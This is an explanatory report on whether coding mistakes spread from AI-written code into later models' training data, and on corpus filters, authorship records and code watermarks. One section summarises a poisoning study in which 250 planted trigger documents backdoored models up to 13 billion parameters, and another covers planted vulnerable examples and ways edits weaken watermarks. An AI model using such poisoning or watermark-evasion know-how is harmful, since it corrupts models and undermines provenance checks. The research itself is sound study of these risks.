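### Generated code that has passed tests

Developers who generate training code on purpose can do much more to keep s low than maintainers of public projects can. Zhang and colleagues describe two usual methods: having a stronger model write the solutions, or running every solution and checking the result. Song and colleagues cite SelfCodeAlign, a 2024 project in which a model wrote its own training examples and the developers validated them by running the code. Other systems use test results as a reward during training.

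This can improve a model because the tests add information that the model didn't have, namely which of its programs work. Suppose a model solves a certain task in 20% of its attempts. In 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct program is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. If the developers keep only correct programs, the model can learn to do on its first attempt what it used to manage one time in five. The tests don't need to be perfect. If they wrongly accept 5% of the faulty programs, the correct share of the training data still rises from 20% to

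0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 83%.

Tasks that the model never solves add nothing to the training data, so easy tasks are overrepresented. This is another way of losing rare content, and developers have to counter it by generating more attempts at hard tasks or adding solutions from other sources.

Tests also remove only the errors they can detect. They will usually catch a phantom package, unless the test system ignores missing imports, but they can miss a deprecated call and will rarely catch `shell=True`. For `shell=True`, s could stay close to 1 even if every program in the training set works.

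## Has a particular error been traced from one model into another?

No published study appears to have followed a coding mistake from one model's output into public code and then into a later model. Researchers have shown that faulty training code leads to faulty output, and that models repeat known bugs from their training data. But in those studies, people had written the bugs or researchers had planted them, and none is known to have come from an earlier assistant.

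### What proof would require

To trace an error from one model into another, someone would have to record a model making it before it appeared in public code, then find it in the code used to train a later model. They would also have to show that the later model makes this error more often than a comparable error that earlier models made equally often but nobody published.

Without the matched mistake, the other findings prove little. Suppose an old model gives a certain invented package name in 2% of its answers to a question, and a new model does so in 5%. The new model may simply invent more names. If the rate for similar unpublished names rose from 2% to 4% over the same period, publication would explain only

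(5 − 2) − (4 − 2) = 1 percentage point

of the increase. He and colleagues list better records of where training data comes from, and controlled experiments that link output to particular data, as open research needs.

### A nonsense phrase with a known history

The best-known attempt to trace an error into language models comes from scientific publishing. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique, but the phrase appears in about two dozen papers. A Russian chemist noticed it in one of them and commented online in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then found a possible source in a two-column article from 1959, where "vegetative" is directly across from "electron microscopy". A scanning program that ignored the gap between the columns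 would join them.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found that the same phrase had also arisen from a second, unrelated mistake. It appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Finding even a very odd error in two places therefore doesn't prove that one was copied from the other.

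To find out when the phrase entered language models, the team gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently wrote the nonsense phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. Witzenberger said in Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* that this gave the team a rough date. The researchers then compared what was known about the models' training data and named Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, as the most likely source. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced the phrase.

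The dating is plausible but not certain, because GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2, and a larger model can memorize rare text that a smaller one doesn't. The case also doesn't show one model learning from another. A scanning program and a translation error produced the phrase, and later models could have learned it from the same web pages as GPT-3. Magazinov suspected that some of the papers had copied machine-generated text, but nobody has shown that a later model learned the phrase from those papers.

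### Errors that several models share

Models from different companies often make the same coding mistakes. They may have learned them from each other's published code, but each case has other possible explanations.

The 104 package names that all five of Churilov's models invented could have spread through AI-written tutorials, but they could also come from human-written ones or from shared naming habits. The web framework Ember, for example, has modules with names like `@ember/service`. Programmers import them by those names, but the modules are part of Ember's main package and can't be installed separately. A model that treats the module name as a package name will name a package that doesn't exist, even if every file it trained on was correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate (2025)* argues more generally that models can make errors even when their training data contains none, although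 they also copy errors from it.

Churilov cannot tell which cause is responsible, and the amount of overlap between models does not identify it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which come from the same company, share only 17.6% of the names that either invents, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies, share 34.2%.

Wang and colleagues attribute ten models' preference for vulnerable library versions to the many tutorials and dependency files that list old releases. Some of those files may be AI-written, but nobody has measured how many, or tested whether the models would favour other versions without them.

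Human-written code is an especially likely source for a common mistake in C:

```c
int *items = malloc(count * sizeof(int));
```

This line reserves memory for a list. If `count` is large enough, the multiplication overflows, so the program reserves far too little memory and may write past the end of it. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that models consistently leave out the check that would prevent this. Telling them to write secure code made no measurable difference on these tasks. The researchers suspect that the models learned to omit the check from C code on the internet, which overwhelmingly lacks it. People had been writing such code for decades before AI assistants existed.

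Finding an error in both the training data and a model's answers doesn't prove that one caused the other. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, examined mistakes in European Union laws that the EU had later corrected. A public legal dataset still contained 1,989 of 2,082 such mistakes. When five models committed to one version, they gave the uncorrected one in 45% of answers, but guessing would give a similar result.

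Gracia then compared a model trained on legal texts that included this dataset with the general model it was built from. If the legal model had learned the mistakes from the dataset, it should have rated the uncorrected passage as more probable in more pairs than the general model did. It did so in slightly fewer pairs, 53.0% compared with 54.6%, a difference small enough to be chance.

### What faulty training code does to a model

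Researchers can test for cause and effect by changing only the training code. He et al. describe an experiment in which researchers removed code that didn't compile and kept the model's design, the amount of training and the rest of the data the same. This made the model's output more correct.

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran a similar test for security. They trained one model on a full set of code and another on the same set after removing code with detectable vulnerabilities. The second model's code had fewer security issues and was about as likely to work. This is good evidence that the choice of training code affects security, but filtering also changes which tasks and programming styles remain. A better comparison would replace each vulnerable example with a secure version of the same program.

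A few bad examples can have a large effect when the training set is small. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023), researchers made 20 examples vulnerable, or 2.9% of a set of about 690. Models trained on the clean set wrote no vulnerable code in the test, but after training on the altered set they wrote it about a third of the time on average, and up to 41%. The test prompts asked for the kind of code the researchers had targeted, so these figures don't apply to ordinary requests. A model's main training corpus also contains far more correct examples to offset the bad ones.

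In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) studied 16,899 naturally occurring bugs from Java projects, each confined to a single statement, together with the programmers' fixes. They looked for the buggy and fixed versions in The Stack v2, the corpus used to train the StarCoder2 models. To search it quickly, they used a compressed index of 50-character stretches of its text.

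| Found in the corpus | Number of bugs | Average commits before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 4,735 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 6,373 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 9,328 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 14,152 |

The team gave each model the code leading up to the bug and had it write the next part five times. The models reproduced the buggy line far more often than the fixed one, most often when the corpus contained only the bug. Having only the fix in the corpus helped little.

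Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two versions. The next table shows how often the fix had the higher geometric mean probability over all the fragments in the line.

| Found in the corpus | StarCoder2-7B | Mellum-4B | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 62% | 64% | 54% |
| Neither version | 57% | 57% | 56% |
| Both versions | 51% | 51% | 49% |
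| Only the bug | 44% | 47% | 44% |

For all three models, the fix did 10–13 points worse when only the bug was in the corpus than when neither version was. This looks like learning from the bug, and seems to be the closest anyone has come to the evidence needed to show inheritance. But the bugs that appeared in the corpus without their fixes had also lasted much longer in their projects. They may have looked more natural to programmers, in which case a model might also favor them without having been trained on them.

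The result also depends on the measure used. When the researchers compared only the least likely fragment in each version, the models favoured the fix in 77–79% of pairs even when only the bug was in the corpus. The search is also imperfect, because a match can cover mostly the surrounding code and miss the few characters that differ between bug and fix.

The models also wrote the buggy line more often than the fix when the corpus contained neither version. Many of these bugs are easy mistakes to make at that point in the program, so a later assistant could repeat an earlier assistant's bug without having learned it from that assistant's code.

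### Why 250 documents can be enough

Deliberately planting a behaviour in a model may take surprisingly few documents. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a rare trigger phrase, then random fragments of text. The researchers wanted the model to write nonsense after the trigger but behave normally otherwise.

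With 250 planted documents, this worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text was 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models. With 100 documents, it did not work reliably for any model.

The number of repositories containing react-codeshift, 237, is close to the experiment's 250, but only by coincidence. The experiment doesn't show that 237 copies are enough to teach a model an invented name, because its trigger had almost no competing examples in the training data. Nonsense followed the trigger nearly every time the model saw it, and adding more clean text didn't change that.

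Training data that contains a stray coding mistake usually also contains correct code for the same task. Suppose 250 files add a row to a table with `df.append` and 750 files use the current method. The old call appears in 25% of the examples. If the corpus grows until 24,750 files use the current method, the old call's share falls to 1%, even though 250 files still contain it.

Anthropic also cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code. Earlier researchers had found such behaviour harder to plant than nonsense. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

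Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what happens when correct and incorrect answers are equally common. Small models trained on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Krestnikov then calculated

P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(incorrect) over all possible errors).

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59%, so it favoured the correct solutions somewhat. Smaller models did not. When the incorrect solutions all followed the same false rule, even the 86-million-parameter model scored only 48.8%.

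Many coding mistakes are more like the false rule than the random errors. A typo may appear once, while `df.append(new_row)` looks much the same in thousands of files. Training may therefore do little to filter out a consistent mistake that is as common as the correct code. But Krestnikov's models were tiny by current standards and learned mathematics rather than programming. The result also changed with a different false rule, for which the correct solutions scored 55.6%.

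Random damage to the training data has a different effect, which depends on its share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

Δ = C · ε^a,

where C and a vary with the model's size and the amount of training. If a were 1, reducing the corrupted share to a tenth would also reduce the harm to a tenth. This formula describes a model's general ability to predict text, so it can't show how often the model would make any particular coding mistake.

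An invented package name such as react-codeshift is rare, like a planted trigger, so a few copies might be enough for a model to learn what usually follows it. But like an ordinary mistake, it competes with correct answers, because a request to update old React code can also lead to the real tools jscodeshift and react-codemod. A model might therefore complete a command that already contains react-codeshift without ever suggesting the name itself.

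### A possible test with react-codeshift

The history of react-codeshift is documented well enough to use the name in a test. It first appeared on GitHub on 17 October 2025. Eriksen registered it on 14 January 2026 and then wrote about it. Researchers could compare models with knowledge cutoffs before and after October 2025, preferably from the same company and without internet access.

The best later model would have a cutoff between those two dates. It could have learned the name from the skill files, but not from Eriksen's article or the new npm package. A model with a later cutoff might suggest react-codeshift because the package now exists, or avoid it because of Eriksen's warning.

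The prompts could ask for commands that do the same jobs as those in the skill files, such as renaming outdated React methods, without mentioning any tool. The researchers would also need comparison names that older models invent about equally often for similar tasks. These names would have to be absent from GitHub, the package registries and published articles, and stay secret until the test was over. The researchers could follow the approach of Churilov, who compared published and unpublished names and settled on the main comparison before checking any registry.

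Suppose the researchers had 99 unpublished names. They would measure how much the rate for each of them, and for react-codeshift, changed between the older and newer models. If publication made no difference and the 100 names were otherwise comparable, react-codeshift would have a 1% chance of showing the largest increase. Asking the same questions thousands more times would measure each rate more precisely, but the researchers would still need the other names, because any single name might become more common for an unrelated reason.

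The rest of the command, which pointed to `react-codeshift/transforms/rename-unsafe-lifecycles.js` in the skill files, could also provide evidence. That file never existed, so a later model that produced both the name and this path would be more likely to have learned them from the skill files. But real tools use similar paths, so a model could also guess this one. The researchers would need to check how often the model attached similar paths to the unpublished names.

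If the rate for react-codeshift didn't rise, that would be weak evidence against inheritance, because corpus builders may have dropped most of the copied files and the name might have appeared in a model's training data once or never. A rise would be more interesting, but the many other differences between the older and newer models could also explain it.

A training experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could take an open model from before October 2025 and continue training several copies on the same code. The training data for one copy would include no skill files, while the data for the others would include the files once, ten times or a hundred times. In another set of runs, they could replace react-codeshift in the files with one of the unpublished names. If each model then suggested the name in its own training files more often than the other name, the files would have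 caused the change.

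## Which records and filters could keep the errors out of training data?

People who build a training corpus can exclude code that AI wrote or code that contains errors. Excluding AI-written code works poorly for recent code, because so much of it has no record of its origin. Filtering for errors is more promising, but the best-documented filters check for duplicates, licences and unreadable text, so they would miss most references to nonexistent packages, deprecated calls and insecure lines.

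### Removing AI code versus removing errors

Suppose AI wrote 30 of every 100 files in a crawl, and 5 of those 30 have an AI marker. Dropping the marked files leaves 25 AI-written files out of 95, so the AI share falls only from 30% to about 26%.

A detector that flags 90% of AI-written files and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones does much better. Of every 100 original files, it leaves 3 AI-written and 63 human-written ones, so the AI share falls to 3/66, or about 4.5%. But it also discards a tenth of the human-written files.

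Removing a given share of AI-written code doesn't remove the same share of errors. Suppose a certain mistake occurs in 2% of human-written files and 3% of AI-written ones. The table compares these two filters with a checker that ignores authorship, finds half of the faulty files, and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. All the numbers are invented.

| Filter | AI share afterwards | Faulty files afterwards | Files discarded |
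|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.30% | 0% |
| Drop marked files | 26% | 2.26% | 5% |
| AI detector | 4.5% | 2.05% | 34% |
| Error checker | 30% | 1.22% | 6% |

Even this mediocre checker nearly halves the error rate, while the detector discards a third of the corpus to lower it only slightly. The detector does better only if AI makes the mistake far more often than people do. For example, if 20% of AI-written files were faulty, the detector would leave 2.8% of files faulty and the checker 4.0%. AI may make the phantom package mistake that much more often, but probably not the mistake of writing insecure or outdated code, because people write so much of it themselves.

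### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

In early 2026 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began asking contributors to declare AI help in each commit. Their documentation gave this example:

`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

The tag named the tool and the model version, followed by any special analysis programs. A corpus builder could have used the version to find code from a model known for a particular mistake.

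In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, removed the model name from the tag, leaving `Assisted-by: LLM`, because he thought naming models gave software companies free advertising and told developers little. Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, wanted to drop the tag entirely because many people left it out and it wasn't clear why the project was collecting the information. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* still specified the short tag in September.

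On 8 October the kernel's leading developers agreed at their annual meeting to abandon the tag, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Only 1,884 of the 18,533 commits for version 7.3 (about 10%) had carried it. One maintainer guessed that around 90% of contributors now use language models. The share of commits made with AI may differ, but if AI had helped with even half of them, about four in five of those would have had no tag.

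Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that some contributors did not know the rule and others left the tag out on purpose, partly because they feared a backlash. Maintainers could do little about it. One wrote on the kernel mailing list that people can simply deny using AI, and that there is no definite proof even when the signs are obvious.

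By November the Linux kernel documentation no longer had a section on attribution. A human must still review AI-generated code and sign off on it. The sign-off shows who is responsible for the code but not who or what wrote it. Participants at the October meeting suggested describing AI use in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes. Git doesn't normally store that email with the code, so a crawler that copies the repository will miss it.

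The kernel's `drivers/staging` directory, which holds unfinished drivers, has a stricter rule. In August its maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, announced that he would reject AI-written changes except for confirmed fixes of real vulnerabilities. According to *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026), a Russian news report, he wants to keep the easy tasks for beginners to learn on, and he thinks AI-written changes are usually easy to recognise. If he is right, the directory will contain little new AI-written code, but people building a training corpus won't be able to tell that from its files.

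### Recording authorship line by line

A commit marker covers a whole change, even if a person wrote most of it. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, proposed a more precise format called *Agent Trace*, which can record the model and the related conversation for individual lines. The companies behind two other coding agents, Devin and Jules, helped draft it, according to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*.

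Suppose an agent writes 40 lines and a person later rewrites ten. Git's `blame` command shows which commit last changed each line, but Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that `blame` can't show whether a person or an AI made the change. With a record of whether a person or an AI wrote each line, a corpus builder could treat the 30 remaining lines as AI-written and keep the other ten.

Agent Trace doesn't specify where tools should store the record, but the location affects whether a crawler collecting training data will pick it up. Git AI, a tool with a similar purpose, stores its records in Git notes, alongside the Git history (Git AI's *Know what AI wrote*). An ordinary copy of a repository doesn't include these notes, so a crawler has to request them separately. The marker count for critical packages did not include them. Copying a file into a new project doesn't copy the notes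 either.

Companies may also remove the records before publishing code, since a link to the original conversation could reveal private information. A line-level format also doesn't help when somebody pastes code from a chat window, unless their editor detects it. These formats could make a cooperative developer's records much better, but they can't solve the kernel's problem with people who didn't want to disclose anything.

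The records would be useful even to a builder who wanted to keep AI code. If testers found that one model version often wrote a certain vulnerable pattern, the builder could search that version's lines first. Researchers could also use the records to trace a mistake from its first author into later models.

### Watermarks in code

A watermark doesn't depend on the user's honesty, because the model hides it in the text. In the best-known scheme, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the preceding text and a key divide the possible next fragments into a green list and a red list. The model slightly favours the green ones. Anyone with the key can then count the green fragments in a file and calculate

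z = (g − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ)),

where T is the number of fragments, g is how many are green, and γ is the share of all possible fragments on the green list. Unmarked text should have a z near zero.

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked function of 200 fragments would contain about 100 green fragments. If a function of that length has 130, z is 30/√50, or 4.2, which would happen by chance in about one in 90,000 unmarked functions.

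If a programmer edits the function so that half of its fragments no longer carry the signal, that half will contain about 50 green fragments, as ordinary text would, and the other half will still contain 65. The total of 115 gives a z of 2.1. A detector with a threshold low enough to catch this function would also flag about one in 60 human-written functions of the same length. Changing one fragment can also affect whether the next one counts as green, because the list for each fragment depends on the text before it. Renaming variables or running an automatic formatter can therefore weaken a watermark without changing what the program does.

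Code also leaves the model fewer choices than prose does. After `import numpy as`, the next word is nearly always `np`, and forcing a different one would make the code odd or break it. Later watermarking schemes mark only the places where the model has several workable options, which protects the code but leaves fewer fragments to count. A single insecure line is too short to carry a reliable signal.

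A corpus builder would also need a working detector from every company whose models write public code. People who run an open model on their own computers can turn the watermark off, since they control how the model picks each fragment. Watermarks could help find long, unedited files written by cooperating companies' models, but would miss much of the other AI-written code.

### Using only older code

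A builder can avoid most of these problems by using only code collected before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Such a corpus would still contain some AI code, because GitHub's Copilot was already available, but the AI share was far smaller than it is now. The first version of The Stack is one such corpus. The BigCode project, run by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, downloaded it before ChatGPT's release.

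A corpus frozen in late 2022 would be almost free of AI code, but a model trained on it would learn to use `df.append`, a pandas call that now fails. The pandas maintainers deprecated the call in January 2022 and removed it in pandas 2.0 in April 2023. The corpus would contain many years of code using the call, less than a year of code written after the deprecation, and nothing written for pandas 2.0.

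Adding some recent code may not be enough to correct this. Suppose the old corpus has 9,000 files that use `df.append`, and a builder adds 1,000 recent files that use the replacement. The old call still appears in 90% of these files. To balance the two, the builder would have to include each recent file nine times or remove 8,000 of the old ones. Repeating the recent files would also repeat any other mistakes in them.

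Older human-written code also contains the insecure patterns, including unchecked memory sizes in C. A corpus limited to that code would have few AI-invented package names, but models produce such names without having learned them. A sensible compromise is to use the older code as a base for general programming, remove what is now outdated, and add only recent code that has passed specific checks.

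### What the usual filters catch

RefineCode, the corpus used to train the open model OpenCoder, is one of the better-documented code datasets. Its builders collected GitHub code up to November 2023 and added material from The Stack v2. They removed very large files and exact duplicates, then looked for near-duplicates.

A common way to find near-duplicates is to compare short runs of words. If A and B are the sets of five-word runs in two files, their similarity is

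J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either. Suppose each file has 500 different runs and they differ by one word in the middle, such as `True` instead of `False` after `shell=`. The change affects five runs, so the files share 495 out of 505, or 98%. Builders often treat files as near-duplicates from about 70%, so only one of these two would survive.

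Deduplication therefore often determines whether a corpus contains a bug or its fix. RefineCode's deduplication favored the copy from the repository with the most stars and used the latest commit as another criterion. Commit dates are more useful than star counts for finding fixes, but neither shows which version is correct. Deduplication removes most copies of a mistake, as with react-codeshift's skill files, but not every copy.

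The builders then removed personal details and copyright notices, and applied more than 130 rules, many for particular programming languages. One rule drops Python files with invalid syntax. Others use measures such as the share of lines that are imports. Finally, the builders reduced the amount of code in some very common languages so that these wouldn't dominate the corpus.

The Stack v2 has a more careful licence check than most. Its builders kept files with a permissive licence or no detected licence, and let owners ask for their code to be removed. They also scanned for known malicious files, but that scan would not flag an ordinary program with a careless shell call.

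Some newer pipelines judge each file's quality. For Seed-Coder, released in 2025, the Chinese company ByteDance trained a small model to score files on qualities such as readability and modularity. A clear, well-organised file that calls `df.append` could easily score well. Popularity is no better as a filter. Training SantaCoder only on files from repositories with at least five stars made the model worse.

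SwallowCode, another 2025 corpus, contains Python files from The Stack v2 that were filtered and then rewritten twice by a language model. The filters removed files with syntax errors or low scores from the checker Pylint. The first rewrite improved the style, and the second made each program self-contained and more efficient. After the same amount of further training, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 17 percentage points higher on the HumanEval coding test with SwallowCode than with Stack-Edu, a corpus chosen for its educational value.

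The next table shows what each type of step would do to the three mistakes from the start of this account.

| Step | Phantom package | Deprecated call | `shell=True` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Removes copies only | May keep the old version | May keep the unsafe version |
| Licence and layout rules | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it |
| Quality classifier | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
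| Syntax check | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Static analysis | Catches it with registry data | Catches it with a list of calls | Catches it with a security rule |
| Running the code | Usually catches it | Catches it only if the call no longer works | Misses it |
| Rewriting by a model | May fix or add it | May fix or add it | May fix or add it |

The static analysis entries depend on the builder's choices. Pylint can report missing imports, but it also flags real packages that aren't installed on the machine. Pylint has no rule against `shell=True`, but Bandit, a security checker for Python, does. The experiment by Xia and Alalfi suggests that removing code with detectable vulnerabilities from the training data makes the resulting model safer.

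Running every file in a crawl is much harder than running short generated examples. Many files are parts of larger programs, need an old version of a library, or depend on a database that isn't there. Keeping only the files that run would discard a lot of good code. Running unknown code also requires isolation, since some of it may be malicious.

Rewriting is the most powerful step and the hardest to predict. A model can replace a nonexistent import with working code, but it can also replace a recent library call that wasn't in its training data with an older one. The higher HumanEval score shows that training on the rewritten code improved general programming ability. HumanEval doesn't measure security or the use of current library versions, so the effect of rewriting on security flaws and outdated calls is unknown.

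### Did the package exist when somebody wrote the import?

Someone building a training dataset could check each package name against the registry as it was on the date of the commit. PyPI and npm publish release dates, so they don't need an archived copy of the registry. If the package's first release came after the commit, the name probably didn't refer to a public package at the time.

The react-codeshift case shows why the registry's date matters. A check against today's registry would accept the skill files, because Eriksen registered the package in January 2026. The files appeared in October 2025, so a check against the registry from that month would reject them, even if an attacker had later registered the name.

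The check has to use the date the content first appeared anywhere, not just its date in one repository. If someone copied the skill files in March 2026, their commit would be dated after the package existed. The builder would therefore have to match the copies to the original first, using an archive's dates where possible.

It also needs a table of packages whose install and import names differ, such as scikit-image, which is imported as `skimage`. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, tested six models and found almost no invented imports on realistic tasks once they had accounted for such names. A builder without a good table could therefore throw out many sound files and few bad ones. Churilov found more invented imports with other prompts, so they may still be a problem.

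Hillah and colleagues also tried to find suspicious packages that do exist. They looked at each package's age, its number of releases, and whether its author and description fields looked normal, then assigned a probability that the package was a problem. In 1,734 pieces of generated code, this method raised ten warnings that a registry check had missed.

All ten warnings came from two packages, and the researchers don't claim that either was malicious. They report p = 0.002 for the difference between the two methods, but that value assumes the warnings are independent. If each package counted once, the same test would give p = 0.5. The experiment shows that the method can flag unusual packages, but not that it can reliably find attacks.

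The method gave each of the two packages a probability of only about 30%. That is low for blocking a developer's work, but a corpus builder can be stricter because losing a few good files does little harm. A builder can also leave out files that use a new package until the registry has had several months to find and remove malware, while a developer must decide right away whether to install it. This delay means the next model will know less about genuine new packages.

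### Was the call already out of date?

Finding deprecated calls requires a list of each call, its replacement, and the library version in which it changed. The checker must also identify what each call refers to. For example, a search for pandas' deprecated `.append(` method would also flag huge numbers of correct lines, because Python's ordinary lists have a current method with the same name. The checker has to determine whether a variable such as `df` is a pandas table, which is easy in some files and impossible in others.

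Dates also make this check more useful. A file from 2019 that uses `df.append` was correct when its author wrote it, and may still be correct if the project requires an old version of pandas. A file from 2026 with the same call and no version limit is wrong. A builder could drop only the recent file, or keep both and put the library version before each one so the model could learn which call belongs with which version.

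The developers of the original StarCoder model put the repository's name, the file's name and a rough star count before some of the training files. Library versions could be added in the same way. This would preserve old code for people who maintain old systems, whereas deleting every deprecated call would remove it. However, models often ignore a version in the prompt, and only an experiment could show whether labelling the training data would help.

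### Did a later commit fix it?

Jahanshahi and Mockus proposed using later changes to code to clean a corpus automatically. Like them, someone building a corpus would search all public project histories for newer versions of each file. They would then replace a file if a commit message showed that a later version fixed a bug or vulnerability.

Only 2.36% of the fixes found were for known CVEs, but the deduplicated version of The Stack v2 still contained files affected by 6,947 different CVEs. A static checker may have no rule for a flaw specific to one program, but the commit that repaired it shows which version was wrong. Searching every project also helps find flawed copies, because a fix in the original can reveal the same flaw in a fork that never received the fix.

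Checking for later fixes can't do much for neglected code. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 58% of the file versions had never changed after creation, and suggest that much of this software has little or no use. Some of those files may be sound and others may contain bugs that nobody has noticed, but the check treats both the same. A dataset builder could give unchanged files less weight, but that would also penalise small programs that didn't need changing.

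The rules for AI assistants in the Linux kernel documentation provide a better record of fixes than keywords do. An assistant that fixes a bug must add a Fixes tag naming the commit that introduced the bug. It should also try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial and verify that the fix works. Someone building a training set could use the tags to find the faulty versions, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

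Chopra suggests keeping only the newest version of each file, a simple alternative that doesn't require judging what a commit did. This would usually include the fix when there is one, but it would also include the newest mistakes, which people have had the least time to find.

### Filters that work against each other

Excluding AI-written code also excludes AI-written fixes. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that the second test release of Linux 7.4 included numerous AI-assisted fixes. If a dataset builder dropped those commits but kept the rest of each file's history, the training data would contain the buggy version. Dropping the whole file would avoid that, but could remove thousands of lines of human-written code because of a one-line fix.

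The hysteria2 example is even harder to filter because Copilot added the `shell=True` call and later helped to remove it. A dataset builder who excluded only the second commit would restore the risky call. Excluding both would require reconstructing a version of the file that may never have existed.

A strict ban on AI code would also rule out SwallowCode, since a model rewrote every program in it. Its builders deliberately used AI-written code, which other builders work hard to exclude, and got a better model. They chose the model that rewrote the code, its instructions and the checks, whereas an AI-written file on GitHub has an unknown author and may not have been reviewed.

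Using a model to judge code creates another conflict, because the judge may make the same mistakes as the code's author. Song and colleagues cite evidence that AI reviewers miss many problems that human reviewers pointed out, even when the models write code well. In their experiment, a model that scored its own programs gave higher scores while the programs got worse.

*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the kernel project now runs several leading models on each patch to weed out invented problems. Using several models helps more when their mistakes differ. If three models each miss 20% of errors independently, all three will miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they all miss the same errors, the figure stays at 20%. The 104 package names that five models all invented suggest that the real figure for phantom packages is much higher than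 it would be if the models' mistakes were independent.

For that mistake, a registry lookup is cheaper and more reliable than another model. A model is more useful where no fixed rule exists, for example in checking whether an outsider can control the text that reaches a shell call. The builder can test the model on files with known flaws, including some that models tend to miss, before using it to remove millions of other files.

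### What AI companies disclose

The companies that make the leading commercial assistants publish little about these choices. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4 lists deduplication and classification among its methods for cleaning training data. OpenAI's 2025 report on GPT-5 mentions filtering for quality and removing personal information. Neither company explained in these reports whether it excludes AI-written code, checks package names, or screens for deprecated calls or known vulnerabilities.

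Developers of open models have been more specific. DeepSeek described using a compiler and a quality model to remove code with syntax errors or poor structure from the data for its first coding models. Alibaba's Qwen team had an earlier model write training code for Qwen2.5-Coder and kept only code that ran. These details are useful but date from 2024.

Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template requires them to describe their main sources and their use of AI-generated data, but not to report how often the code contains a particular error or what share of faulty files the filters removed. A company could estimate both figures by testing a random sample before and after filtering, and could report them without publishing the corpus.
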